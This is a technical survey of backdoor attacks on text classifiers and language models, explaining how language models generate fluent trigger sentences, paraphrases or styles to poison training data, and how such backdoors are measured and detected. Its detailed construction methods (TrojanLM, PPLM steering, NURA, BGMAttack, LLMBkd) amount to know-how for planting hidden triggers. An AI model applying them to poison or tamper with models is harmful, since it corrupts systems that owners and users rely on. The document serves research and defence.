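# Backdoor triggers written by language models: how fluent, context-fitting trigger text is made, what victim models learn from it, and how well it hides

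## Backdoors in text models, and why attackers moved on from fixed sentences

A backdoor in a text model is a hidden behaviour, trained into the model, that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The model works as its owner expects on all other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. The idea came from computer vision. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 2017 experiment in which stickers on stop signs caused an image classifier to misread the signs. Attacks on text classifiers followed within two years.

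Suppose a film website trains a sentiment classifier, a model that labels reviews as positive or negative, on ten thousand reviews. An attacker with access to the training data takes a hundred negative reviews, adds the sentence "My umbrella is green" to each, and changes their labels to positive. Since everything else in those reviews is negative, the classifier learns to link the umbrella sentence with the positive label. After training, it still labels "The story drags and the jokes fall flat" as negative, but it labels the same review as positive if the umbrella sentence is added. The classifier is called the victim model, and the umbrella sentence is its trigger.

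The poison in this example is dirty-label, meaning that the hundred reviews carry a label any human reader would call wrong. A clean-label attacker would add the umbrella sentence to reviews that are already positive and leave the labels alone, so that a person checking the data would find nothing mislabelled. The model then learns the trigger less strongly, because the praise in the review already accounts for the label. Fendley and colleagues cite one attack that reached 90% success with 0.145% of the data poisoned when the labels were wrong, but needed 1.5% when they were right. Language models are well suited to clean-label attacks. In *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023), a language model writes training texts in a chosen style, such as that of the Bible or of tweets, so that the style acts as the trigger while the content still matches the label.

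### Poisoned data and tampered models

Two threat models recur in this literature. In data poisoning, the attacker alters only a small part of the training data, and the victim trains on that data with their own code. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (Dai and Chen, 2019) assumes such an attacker, who knows neither the model's design nor the training algorithm. This assumption is realistic where developers gather text from the open web. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who plants text on websites for crawlers to collect and controls less than 3% of the resulting training set.

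Under model poisoning the attacker trains the model and publishes it, and the victim downloads it. Here the attacker has far more freedom but faces an obstacle of a different sort. Most people who download a pretrained model go on to fine-tune it, that is, they continue its training on data for their own task, and this can erase the backdoor. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, wrote the attacker's problem as

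$$\theta_P = \arg\min_\theta \, \mathcal{L}_P(\mathrm{FT}(\theta))$$

where θ stands for the weights the attacker releases, FT for the victim's fine-tuning, and the loss L_P measures how badly the backdoor works once fine-tuning is over. The attacker does not control FT and has to anticipate it. Their method penalises weights at which a step of fine-tuning would push the backdoor loss up. When the attacker had only reviews from the film site IMDb to practise on, plain training on poisoned data left a backdoor that worked on 14.5% of inputs after the victim's fine-tuning, against 99.8% with the penalty. The gap was not general: with Yelp or Amazon reviews as practice material, the plain method already reached 100%.

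An attacker who trains the model can redesign the loss function, rewrite the internal representation of single words, and add counter-examples that sharpen the trigger. A high success rate for a model tampered with in this way is poor evidence that a few planted web pages would do the same, because an attacker who only poisons data controls only the examples. Papers do not always separate the two cases. Fendley and colleagues observe that many data-poisoning studies assume knowledge of the victim's training procedure, which lets the researchers check beforehand that the poison works.

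### How researchers measure a backdoor

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the victim gives the output the attacker wants. With N triggered inputs x′, a victim model M and a target output y_t, it is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\big(M(x'_i)=y_t\big)$$

where the indicator 𝕀 is 1 when the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. If 285 of 300 triggered negative reviews come out as positive, the rate is 95%.

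The success rate depends heavily on which inputs go into N. A review that was already positive would count as a success without any backdoor, so Kurita and colleagues count only inputs from outside the target class. A model with no backdoor still makes some mistakes on these inputs. Their unpoisoned sentiment classifier called 4.2% of the triggered negative sentences positive. A success rate therefore means little without a clean model's rate on the same altered texts, and this comparison becomes more important as the trigger changes more of the text. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) examined attacks that use a writing style or sentence structure as the trigger, and concluded that the backdoor was not the main cause of their high success rates.

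Performance on clean inputs shows whether the victim model still does its intended task, and the metric depends on the task. Researchers usually measure accuracy for classifiers. They score translation by BLEU, which compares word sequences with a reference translation, and question answering by the share of answers that match the reference exactly. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023), a survey, adds ROUGE, another overlap score, for summaries. An attacker wants no visible drop in performance, because a drop would prompt the owner to look for a cause.

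The poisoning rate is the fraction of training samples that were altered. Dai and Chen trained on 10,000 film reviews, so a rate of 1% meant 100 poisoned reviews. At that rate, the attack success rate was 95.47% with a fifteen-word trigger sentence and 81.96% with a five-word one. The model poisoned with the fifteen-word trigger was 84.37% accurate on clean reviews, compared with 84.50% for a clean model.

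The poisoning percentage that works on one dataset is a poor guide to what works on a dataset of a different size. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Within the range they tested, success was predicted by the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the data, and they found the same pattern in fine-tuning. Older papers mostly report shares, so working out the count behind each one is useful.

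False activation occurs when the backdoor fires on an input that doesn't contain the intended trigger. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, measure it by adding text similar to the trigger, such as a fragment of the trigger sentence, to inputs outside the target class and counting how many the victim assigns to the target class. Souly and colleagues report the opposite, "near-trigger accuracy", which is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. Both figures measure how the model behaves when a near-trigger is present, but not how often real users write one.

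Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of m words it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(w_1,\dots,w_m) = P(w_1,\dots,w_m)^{-1/m} = 2^{-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log_2 P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})}$$

where each P on the right is the probability the model gives to a word after reading the words before it. Take four words with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their base-2 logarithms are −1, −2, −1 and −2, which average −1.5, and 2 to the power 1.5 is about 2.83. The model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely words at each step.

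Inserting a fifth word with a probability of 0.001 in the middle, with the other four probabilities unchanged, raises the perplexity to about 9.1, more than triple its previous value. A filter can find such a word by deleting each word in turn and checking whether the perplexity falls sharply. The score also depends on which model supplies the probabilities. The usual choice in this field is GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, and text from a generator built on GPT-2 is likely to get a low perplexity from it whether or not a reader would find the text natural.

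### From rare words to generated text

An attacker on an image classifier can put a few odd pixels in a corner without disturbing the rest of the image, but text has no place where a change is sure to be harmless. Chen, Salem and colleagues point out in *BadNL* (2021) that adding one letter turns "not" into "knot" and may reverse the meaning of a sentence. The attacker therefore needs a trigger that changes the meaning little, that the victim model can learn, and that does not appear by chance.

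Common words make poor triggers. If "the" were the trigger, the backdoor would fire on nearly every input and the owner would notice at once. Kurita and colleagues add that fine-tuning would overwrite the backdoor's link to such a frequent word. They therefore chose rare strings such as "cf", which hardly anyone types by accident. But a rare string is conspicuous because it doesn't fit the sentence around it. Yang and colleagues confirmed on film reviews that deleting it lowers the perplexity of the text far more than deleting a word at random.

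A year before Kurita and colleagues, Dai and Chen had published the main alternative, a static trigger, which is one fixed sentence of ordinary words inserted into every poisoned input. They chose a remark about when and with whom the writer saw the film, which could fit almost anywhere because it was not closely tied to the content of any one review. They inserted it at random points in the training texts, even in the middle of another sentence, so that the victim model would respond to it wherever it appeared. The attacker would take care to place it between sentences, where it reads smoothly, only when using the backdoor. The poisoned training texts were therefore more visibly damaged than the inputs that later activated the backdoor.

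Every word in such a sentence is normal, and Yang and colleagues found that it gets past the deletion test that exposes rare words. But the repetition makes it easier to find. At a poisoning rate of 1%, Dai and Chen's sentence appeared word for word in 100 of the 10,000 training reviews, so a count of repeated phrases would reveal it. The victim model's decision also depends on a fixed set of words. The follow-up paper, *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020), used this in a defence that looks for the input words that matter most to the model's output.

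The sentence also does not fit its surroundings. A remark chosen to work in any film review does not fit a particular one well, and it would be out of place in a legal question or a news text.

Fixed trigger sentences can also cause false activation, in which ordinary text sets off the backdoor, though a long sentence was supposed to prevent this. Yang and colleagues put a backdoor into BERT, a widely used text encoder from Google, using a single sentence about watching the film with friends at a cinema one weekend. The full sentence had a success rate of 95.97%. A fragment that kept only the mention of friends still reached 94.41%, one that kept the weekend 92.65%, and one that kept the cinema 39.59%. On a clean model, none of the fragments exceeded 7%. The attention weights, which show roughly how much each word contributes to the decision, were spread over the whole trigger sentence, so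 part of it could be enough to change the result. Many honest reviewers mention going to the cinema with friends, and some of their negative reviews would be classified as positive.

One response was to make the trigger a combination of ordinary words. In *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (2020), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues use, for instance, two common words occurring together, and have a language model write a sentence that contains both and suits the passage. Li and colleagues dropped fixed words and had a language model continue each input with a new sentence, so the trigger matches the text's topic and tone, and poisoned samples need not share a phrase. In *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* (2023), a generative model rewrites the entire text instead of adding a sentence, and the rewriting is the trigger.

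Input-specific triggers remove the repetition and much of the misfit, but what the victim learned is no longer obvious, as it was with static triggers like the umbrella sentence. When every poisoned text carries different words, the victim must be responding to something else the texts share. This is most likely a generator artefact, a statistical regularity in the generator's prose that a classifier can learn even when readers do not notice it. Checks for false activation can therefore no longer rely on fragments of a fixed sentence. They need to cover ordinary fluent texts and texts that innocent users wrote with the help of a language model.

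### Hidden from whom

Nearly every paper in this field claims "stealth", but the word has several meanings. Fendley and colleagues found that authors use it to mean a low poisoning rate, unchanged performance on clean inputs, correct labels, or being hard to detect. How hard a backdoor is to detect also depends on who or what is looking for it.

A trigger can be hidden from readers, from text filters, or from detectors that query the model. It is hidden from readers if someone who looks through the training data, or through the inputs to a running system, sees nothing odd, and only tests with people can establish this. Text filters examine the text alone and flag high perplexity, bad grammar or words whose removal makes a passage more fluent. The automatic scores in *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* (perplexity, grammar errors and similarity to the original text) are direct evidence about filters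 but only indirect evidence about readers. STRIP, one of the best-known detectors that query the model, adds extra words to an input and checks whether the prediction changes. An ordinary prediction varies as unrelated text is added, whereas a triggered one tends to stay the same because the trigger outweighs the other words. This type of detector does not depend on how well the trigger reads, so it can catch even a perfectly fluent sentence if the victim model reacts to it too strongly.

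## How language models are made to write the trigger

Triggers that differ from text to text must still have something in common, or the victim model can't learn to recognize them. Some researchers fix a few words and let a language model vary the sentence around them. Others rely on the model's typical phrasing, or prompt it to write in a particular style.

### Sentences built around chosen words

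In TrojanLM, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, a small part of the trigger is still fixed. The attacker chooses one or more ordinary words as keywords and can combine them with a logical rule, such as requiring that two keywords both appear. For each text the attacker poisons, a generator writes a new sentence that contains the keywords and fits the passage. The attacker then inserts it at a random point between existing sentences.

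Putting the keywords in natural sentences hides the trigger and can also help the backdoor respond to users' own writing. One of the systems that Zhang and colleagues attack completes text that a user has begun, such as an email. The attacker doesn't write that text, so the backdoor has to respond when users happen to include the keywords in their own sentences. A victim model trained on keywords inserted at random might not respond to them in normal prose.

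GPT-2 seems the obvious generator, but it cannot easily include a word on demand. Like most text generators it works from left to right, so the probability of each word depends only on the words before it. Write w_{1:n} for a sentence of n words, and suppose its i-th word has to be some keyword w. The probability of the whole sentence under that condition splits into two factors:

$$p(w_{1:n}\mid w_i=w)=p(w_{1:i-1}\mid w_i=w)\cdot p(w_{i+1:n}\mid w_{1:i-1},w)$$

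The factor on the far right describes GPT-2's ordinary task of continuing a text, in this case one that ends in w. The other factor describes the opening that comes before w, and GPT-2 can't directly sample an opening to fit a word that comes later. It can score any single opening by how likely w is to follow it. But sampling correctly would require comparing that opening with all the others, and a vocabulary of about 50,000 word pieces allows about 3 × 10²³ openings of five pieces.

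Generating sentences until one happens to contain the keywords is impractical. If two keywords each appear independently in one sentence out of 10,000, only one sentence in 100 million contains both. Zhang and colleagues also considered editing an existing sentence, but it is hard to find one that suits both the keywords and the passage. Models that fill blanks in a sentence were another option, but the methods available at the time could not easily guarantee that the keywords would appear.

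Zhang and colleagues put the keywords before the sentence, so that a left-to-right model can take account of them as it writes. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on examples with a fixed layout. Each example starts with a context sentence between two markers, followed by the keywords, each preceded by a numbered marker. The sentence the model has to write follows a separator and has a numbered placeholder wherever a keyword belongs. They call the result a context-aware generative model.

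The paper illustrates this with the context "The new TV series is so popular on Netflix" and two numbered keywords, Bob (1) and Alice (2). The model writes a sentence with placeholder 2 before placeholder 1, and replacing them with the keywords gives "Alice's boyfriend Bob is a great fit for this series." The model also determines where each keyword goes, so their order can differ from the list's. If an attempt fails, the program starts the sentence again.

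Zhang and colleagues built the training examples without manual labelling. They split a collection of web articles into sentences and drew 2 million pairs of neighbouring sentences at random. In each pair, they randomly chose one sentence as the target, used the other as its context, and took two to five words from the target as keywords. Because the context could come before or after the target, the model can write a sentence to precede or follow a given one. It doesn't use both neighbours at once, because Zhang and colleagues thought that would restrict it too much, so an inserted sentence may connect well with the text on one side and badly with the text on the other.

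The language model generated the text with nucleus decoding, which at each step keeps the smallest set of words whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold and draws one of them at random. If four candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05 and the threshold is 0.9, the method draws from the first three. This excludes unlikely words but still allows the same context and keywords to produce many different sentences.

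The sentences are grammatical and stay close to the topic, but they do not always make sense, especially when the keywords are unrelated to the passage. In the paper's samples, an official of an American football team talks about seeing a potato in the uniform, and a solar eclipse drops frozen light on a forest.

### Why single keywords need counter-examples

Requiring two keywords is supposed to prevent false activation, since far fewer comments mention both Alice and Bob than mention Alice. But poisoned texts alone don't teach the victim this rule. If every poisoned text contains both names, a victim that reacts to Alice alone fits the training data as well as one that checks for both.

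Zhang and colleagues found that victim models learned to react to one keyword alone. In toxic-comment detection with a noun and a verb as the keywords, BERT correctly classified only 57% of the comments containing just one of them. XLNet, another pretrained text model, correctly classified 20%.

For every sentence with both keywords, the generator also wrote two sentences that each contained only one of them, and the texts that received these sentences kept their correct output. A victim model that reacted to one name alone, such as Alice, would then make errors during training, which trained it to check for both. Accuracy on comments with one keyword rose to 94% for BERT and 98% for XLNet, so a defender who tests suspicious words one at a time would find little.

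The counter-examples also limit what else the victim can learn. The same generator writes the sentences with one keyword and those with two, so its phrasing appears with both correct and attacker-chosen labels and cannot predict the target label by itself. Single-keyword triggers lack these counter-examples, so the generator's phrasing may contribute to the attack. When Zhang and colleagues inserted a noun alone into comments instead of a generated sentence containing it, the attack's success rate at getting harmless comments classified as toxic fell from 99.3% to 49.0%. With a noun and a verb, it fell only from 94.8% to 93.0%.

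They say sentences have an advantage because a sentence amplifies the pattern of the keywords. The toxic-comment figures could also be explained partly by the generator's phrasing, but the question-answering figures could not, since the advantage of generated sentences there was larger with two keywords.

The attacker in TrojanLM releases a tampered model, so they can also change how it is trained. Zhang and colleagues put a small classifier on top of the language model and update the classifier on clean examples only, to imitate the victim's later fine-tuning. They update the language model on both clean and poisoned examples, with the poisoned ones weighted four times as heavily. When they used the same sentences as ordinary poisoned data, without this training method, the backdoor was somewhat weaker but still worked.

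### Continuations with no fixed words

In Li and colleagues' attack, the attacker gives a generator model the text as a prefix and uses whatever it generates next as the trigger. To activate the backdoor later, the attacker has the same generator continue a new text. The attacker doesn't specify which feature the victim model should learn, so the attack relies entirely on artefacts the generator leaves in its text.

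Li and colleagues' simpler generator is an LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes text one word at a time while keeping a running memory of earlier words. It must be trained on text about topics similar to the target task's. They used 9,571 of the toxic comments, about 6% of the full collection, but a real attacker would have to find comparable text elsewhere.

The LSTM generates text by beam search, which looks for a sentence that is probable as a whole. The search keeps a fixed number of unfinished sentences, called the beam width. At each step it extends each sentence with every word in the vocabulary, scores the results, and keeps the best. It stops at a maximum length and returns the highest-scoring sentence.

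Beam search with a width of 1 is greedy decoding, which picks the most likely word at each step and can miss more likely sentences. Suppose a continuation can begin with "The" (probability 0.6) or "I" (0.4). After "The", no word has a probability above 0.3, but after "I", "agree" has a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "The", so its first two words have a combined probability of at most 0.18. A beam width of 2 keeps both openings and finds "I agree", which has a probability of 0.36.

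A highly probable sentence can still sound unnatural. Li and colleagues report that the LSTM often writes the same clause two or three times in a row. Each repetition makes the next more predictable, so the perplexity stays low. A filter that removes high-perplexity text would therefore miss a sentence that any reader would find odd.

The paper usually describes the generated sentence as a suffix that follows the original text, but in its analysis of sentence length, the generated sentence replaces the second half of the original. This inconsistency matters for toxic comments because a classifier with no backdoor might also label a comment harmless once half of the insult is gone, and that result would be counted as a successful attack.

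### How PPLM steers GPT-2 towards a topic

To get more natural sentences without collecting text on the right topics, Li and colleagues turned to a method called PPLM. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, developed it for a harmless purpose, which was to control the topic or sentiment of GPT-2's output without retraining the model. They start from the relation

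$$p(x\mid a)\propto p(a\mid x)\,p(x)$$

where x is a text and a is the attribute it should have, such as a military topic. GPT-2 supplies p(x), the probability of the text. A much simpler attribute model supplies p(a|x), which measures how well the text fits the attribute.

The simplest attribute model is a bag of words, which is a list of terms typical of a topic. If p_{t+1} holds GPT-2's probabilities for the next word and w_1 to w_k are the words on the list, the fit is

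$$\log p(a\mid x)=\log\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_{t+1}[w_i]$$

If the military words have a combined probability of 0.02 at some point in the text, the score is −3.91, and if they have a combined probability of 0.10, it is −2.30. The formula does not favour any particular word on the list, so GPT-2 can still generate one that fits the sentence.

PPLM raises this score by changing GPT-2's hidden states and leaving its weights alone. As GPT-2 works through a text, it stores a set of vectors for the words so far, and its prediction of the next word depends on earlier words only through these vectors. Dathathri and colleagues call them H_t. They add a correction ΔH_t, which starts at zero. For each update they compute u, the gradient of the topic score with respect to this correction, and then set

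$$\Delta H_t\leftarrow\Delta H_t+\alpha\,\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert^{\gamma}}$$

The gradient u is the direction in which a small change to the stored vectors raises the topic score fastest. The denominator rescales the gradient, the exponent γ controls how strongly, and the step size α sets how far the vectors move. Dathathri and colleagues repeat the update 3 to 10 times. GPT-2 then recomputes its probabilities from the updated vectors and draws a word, and the procedure repeats for the next word.

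The method also makes words related to the topic more likely, even when they are not on the list. Given the opening "The issue focused", unmodified GPT-2 wrote about police officers and recent deaths. With the military list it wrote about defence spending and deploying troops, and with the science list it wrote about philosophers and quantum mechanics.

Pushing for the topic alone would soon produce nonsense, so PPLM holds the text close to GPT-2's normal output in two ways. One is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, here between the steered and the unsteered model. The other is to draw each word from a blend of the two distributions,

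$$x_{t+1}\sim\frac{1}{\beta}\,\tilde p_{t+1}^{\,\gamma_{gm}}\;p_{t+1}^{\,1-\gamma_{gm}}$$

where p̃ is the steered distribution, p the original, and β a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dathathri and colleagues found that values of γ_gm between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well. Take a topic word to which steering gives a probability of 0.2, though unsteered GPT-2 gives it only 0.0001. At γ_gm = 0.9 its weight before normalisation is about 0.09, less than half that of a word which both versions rate at 0.2.

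In tests with the topic lists, human annotators judged 11.1% of ordinary GPT-2 samples and 46.9% of steered ones to be on topic. Average fluency on a five-point scale was 3.60 for the ordinary samples and 3.39 for the steered ones.

Li and colleagues set the step size α to 0.03 and used three iterations. If γ is 1, each step has length α, so three steps can move a layer's stored vectors by at most 0.09. Larger steps or more iterations tie the sentence more closely to the topic but damage it, and the paper mentions output that only repeats the word "president". Smaller values leave GPT-2's prose nearly unchanged but give the attacker less control over the topic. The gradient computations also make PPLM slow, so Li and colleagues could produce only about 200,000 poisoned sentences for an English–French training set of about 40 million sentence pairs.

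Li and colleagues could control the topic of the triggers, so they tested whether the victim had learned to react to it. They used seven of their nine word lists, including law, politics and religion, for the poisoned training texts, and the other two, military and monsters, for the triggers that tested the backdoor. The backdoor still worked on the new topics, so the topic can't have been the main signal. But GPT-2's phrasing, any traces left by PPLM's steering, and the position of the sentence were the same in training and testing, and the test doesn't show which of these the victim relied on.

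### A trigger that works for only one text

A trigger sentence can be unique to one text and still work in any other. NURA, the attack in *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023), has GPT-2 continue each text, as the attack of Li and colleagues does. Unlike that attack, NURA trains the generator together with the victim model and is meant to make each trigger work only in the text it was written for.

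Li and colleagues use generators that receive no feedback from the victim. In NURA, the victim's errors on poisoned texts flow back into GPT-2 as gradients, so that GPT-2 gradually writes sentences this particular victim finds easier to recognise. The obstacle is that choosing a word is an all-or-nothing step, and gradients do not pass through it. Zhou and colleagues get round this with an approximation called Gumbel-softmax. If p_j(k) is the probability of word k at position j, they replace it with

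$$\tilde p_j(k)=\frac{\exp\big((\log p_j(k)+g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{V}\exp\big((\log p_j(l)+g_l)/\tau\big)}$$

where each g is a random number, V is the size of the vocabulary, and τ is a temperature. Instead of one definite word, the victim receives a weighted mixture of word vectors. At a low temperature nearly all the weight falls on a single word, so the mixture is almost a real choice, yet a small change in GPT-2's probabilities still changes it smoothly.

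Left to itself, GPT-2 could drift into gibberish that the victim recognises perfectly. A KL penalty, similar to PPLM's, therefore keeps its word probabilities near those of the original GPT-2. The full training objective is

$$\mathcal L=\lambda_1\,\mathcal L_{\text{classify}}+\lambda_2\,\mathcal L_{\text{cross}}+\lambda_3\,\mathcal L_{\text{KL}}$$

where L_classify covers clean texts with their correct labels and poisoned texts with the attacker's labels, and the three weights add up to 1.

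The middle term ties each trigger to its text. Zhou and colleagues take the sentence that GPT-2 wrote for text B, attach it to text A, and train the victim to give A its correct label. Because generated sentences now also appear with correct labels, the victim can't rely on their presence alone to predict the target label and has to use some relation between the sentence and the text it follows. TrojanLM's correctly labelled examples with single keywords similarly keep the victim from learning a simpler rule from the poisoned data.

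To test whether a trigger works only in the text it was written for, it can be inserted into another text to see how often the victim still classifies that text correctly. On two-class film reviews, a victim that assigns every such text to the target class is right about half the time, because about half of the reviews already belong there. Zhou and colleagues report 49.94% accuracy for a fixed rare word. Their own attack reached 52.49% without the cross-trigger term, so nearly every borrowed sentence still set off the backdoor. Adding the term raised accuracy to 88.90% but slightly lowered the attack success rate.

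A trigger worded for one input therefore doesn't necessarily work only on that input. Feedback to the generator also contributed to the result. When the cross-trigger term was used but GPT-2 was left unchanged, the victim classified 70.02% of these reviews correctly. With feedback, GPT-2 had apparently learned to include something in each sentence that linked it to the text it was written for.

NURA is a model-poisoning attack because its attacker trains the victim. *Backdoor NLP Models via AI-Generated Text* (Du, Ju and colleagues, 2024) adapts the tuned generator for attackers who can only plant data and get no feedback from the victim. The generator is first trained against a separate classifier that recognises some attribute of text, again with Gumbel-softmax and a KL penalty. A model must be able to detect the attribute, but it need not be obvious to a reader. This training is meant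 to make the generated text easier for any later victim to distinguish from human writing.

The attribute must differ from the target label. If the generator continued a negative review in a positive tone, a positive label from the victim model could be correct, and there would be no backdoor. Du and colleagues give toxicity as an example of a suitable attribute for a sentiment classifier. They use GPT-2 to continue short texts, such as single sentences, and a paraphrasing model, Parrot T5, to rewrite long film and restaurant reviews.

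### Rewriting the whole text

When a generator rewrites the whole text, there is no inserted sentence for a reader or a program to find. *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* presents one such attack, BGMAttack. The attacker takes training texts from outside the target class, replaces each with the generator's paraphrase, and changes the label to the target. To use the backdoor, the attacker has the same generator paraphrase a new text. Earlier work did something similar by translating texts into Chinese and back with Google Translate.

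BGMAttack treats the generator as a black box, so the attacker needs no access to its weights or gradients. The paper compares three generators. The March 2023 version of ChatGPT is prompted to paraphrase a text in clearly different wording, with the same sentiment and a similar length. BART, tuned to summarise news articles, rewrites the text by summarising it. mBART, a translation model, translates the text into another language, such as German or Chinese, and back.

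According to the paper, the trigger lies in the generator's word probabilities. Each language model learned from different text, so each has its own tendencies in which word it puts after another. These tendencies appear throughout a paraphrase that the model writes.

This explanation is plausible, but the victim model could instead have learned simpler signals. Summaries tend to be shorter than their sources, so length alone could distinguish BART's texts. Asking ChatGPT for clearly different wording also pushed it towards unusual words. In one of the paper's samples, a customer complains that a product turned their finger green, and ChatGPT rewrites this as a "digit" that acquired a "green hue". A victim model could learn to recognise such words without learning subtler patterns such as a language model's word probabilities.

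The paper also describes a quality filter, which discards paraphrases with very high perplexity or repeated phrases. The filter applies only to training texts, so the texts that later activate the backdoor may be rougher than those the victim model learned from. BGMAttack alters about 30% of the texts outside the target class, or roughly 15% of the whole training set. For the 25,000 IMDb film reviews, that is about 3,750 paraphrases with wrong labels. Li and colleagues altered much less in their attacks, at most 3% of the data for toxic comments.

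An attacker who uses a commercial chatbot depends on one particular model, because the backdoor responds to that model's prose. The company that runs the model can change or withdraw it at any time. The paper describes a plan to release its full datasets because later versions of the generators might not reproduce them. Paraphrasing by a specific model is now a standard kind of trigger, and *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), a paper on defences, lists it among the known ones.

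### Asking for a style and keeping the labels correct

*Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* presents LLMBkd, an attack in which GPT-3.5 rewrites texts in a style the attacker chooses. The attacker only has to describe the style, whereas earlier style attacks needed a collection of texts in that style and a model trained to imitate them. The paper tries 14 styles, including those of the Bible, Shakespeare, lawyers, sports commentators and TikTok users.

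The poison is clean-label, which is easy to achieve because chat models can follow instructions. For a sentiment classifier with "positive" as the target label, the attacker asks GPT-3.5 to rewrite reviews in the chosen style with positive content, even if the originals were negative, so that the text matches its label. To use the backdoor later, the attacker asks for the same style with negative content. For news topics, changing the content would mean inventing a different story, so the attacker rewrites only articles that already belong to the target topic.

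The victim learns the trigger less well when the poisoned texts are correctly labeled, so the paper compensates by selecting which rewritten texts to use. It scores them all with a classifier trained on clean data and starts with those given the lowest probability of the target label. Training adjusts the victim very little on texts it already classifies correctly with high confidence, but a lot on texts it gets wrong, and the style may be the easiest feature to adjust to.

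For this step, the attacker needs to know the victim's model type but not its weights. Selection probably also favours texts in which GPT-3.5 failed to produce the requested sentiment, so the chosen poison may have less accurate labels than the rewritten texts as a whole.

Any attack that rewrites text can change its formatting as well as its style. Sentences in SST-2, a widely used set of film-review excerpts, have lower-case openings and spaces before punctuation marks, while GPT-3.5 writes with normal capitals and spacing. A victim model could use these differences to separate the rewritten sentences from the originals without ever learning a style. In the paper, the researchers therefore edited their poisoned texts to match the dataset's formatting, and they state that, to their knowledge, nobody had done so before. Formatting may thus have been part of the trigger in earlier experiments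 on SST-2.

LLMBkd includes a "default" version, in which GPT-3.5 rewrites the text without any instruction about style. This is close to BGMAttack with correct labels, and it shows how much the generator's own writing habits can contribute to the attack. With 1% poisoned data and careful selection, the default version succeeded on 39.7% of triggered film reviews, compared with 96.7% for biblical style. On news topics, it reached 96.1%. GPT-3.5's habits were evidently a stronger signal in news text than in film reviews.

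A distinctive style is easier for the victim model to learn but also easier for people to notice. The paper's biblical version of a lukewarm film review opens with "Lo", which hardly any modern reviewer would write. The paper acknowledges this conflict and suggests attackers would look for a style between the extremes. It adds that flawless grammar can also look out of place where people normally write carelessly.

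In *AutoBackdoor* (2025), an automated agent writes both the trigger and the response the victim model should learn. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) extends style triggers from classifiers to systems that generate text.

### What the poisoned texts have in common

The table lists the signal that the victim model can learn from each construction, and the kind of innocent text most likely to contain the same signal. A check for false activation would have to start with that text.

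| Attack | What the generator writes | Label of the poisoned text | What carries the signal | Innocent text most likely to set it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanLM (Zhang and colleagues) | A new sentence around chosen words | The attacker's target | The keywords | A text that happens to contain all the keywords |
| LSTM or PPLM continuation (Li and colleagues) | A sentence that continues the text | The attacker's target | The generator's habits | A text that a user continued with the same generator |
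| NURA (Zhou and colleagues) | A continuation that works only with its own text | The attacker's target | The generator's habits and the match between sentence and text | A text that the same tuned generator continued |
| BGMAttack (*ChatGPT as an Attack Tool*) | A paraphrase of the whole text | The attacker's target | The generator's habits | A text that a user had the same model paraphrase |
| LLMBkd (*Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries*) | A version of the whole text in a requested style | Correct | The style, with some help from the generator's habits | A text that a person wrote in that style |

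## What theory says about triggers that are both effective and invisible

A backdoored victim model has to tell triggered texts from clean ones, so the two must differ in some way. The less they differ, the less reliably any model can separate them. A short derivation shows how much they must differ for a given success rate.

### The basic limit

Let P be the distribution of clean inputs that an attacker wants the victim to get wrong, such as the negative reviews that users send to a sentiment classifier. Let Q be the distribution of these inputs once they carry the trigger, and let A be the set of texts on which the trained victim gives the attacker's output. The attack success rate is Q(A), the probability that a triggered text is in A. The false activation rate is P(A), the probability that a clean text is in A, which here includes ordinary mistakes unrelated to the backdoor.

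The total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of texts:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_{S}\,\lvert Q(S)-P(S)\rvert=1-\sum_{x}\min\{P(x),Q(x)\}$$

The sum on the right runs over all possible texts and measures how much the two distributions overlap. Identical distributions have a distance of 0. If no text can occur under both, the distance is 1. Since A is one of the sets S, its gap can't exceed the largest one:

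$$\mathrm{ASR}-\text{false activation}=Q(A)-P(A)\le\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

If the distance is 0.3 and the backdoor fires on 2% of clean texts, it can succeed on at most 32% of triggered ones. Suppose triggered and clean reviews differ only in a stock phrase, which appears in 32% of the triggered reviews and 2% of the clean ones. A victim model that reacts only to the phrase reaches this limit exactly. To succeed on 90% of triggered reviews, it would also have to react to many reviews without the phrase, and it can't tell which of those are triggered. By the inequality, the backdoor would then fire on at least 60% of clean reviews, and in this example it would fire on about 86%.

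The derivation does not depend on how the victim acquired the set A, so the limit holds for every model size, training method and poisoning rate. But it is only an upper bound, so a large distance doesn't guarantee that the victim will learn the trigger.

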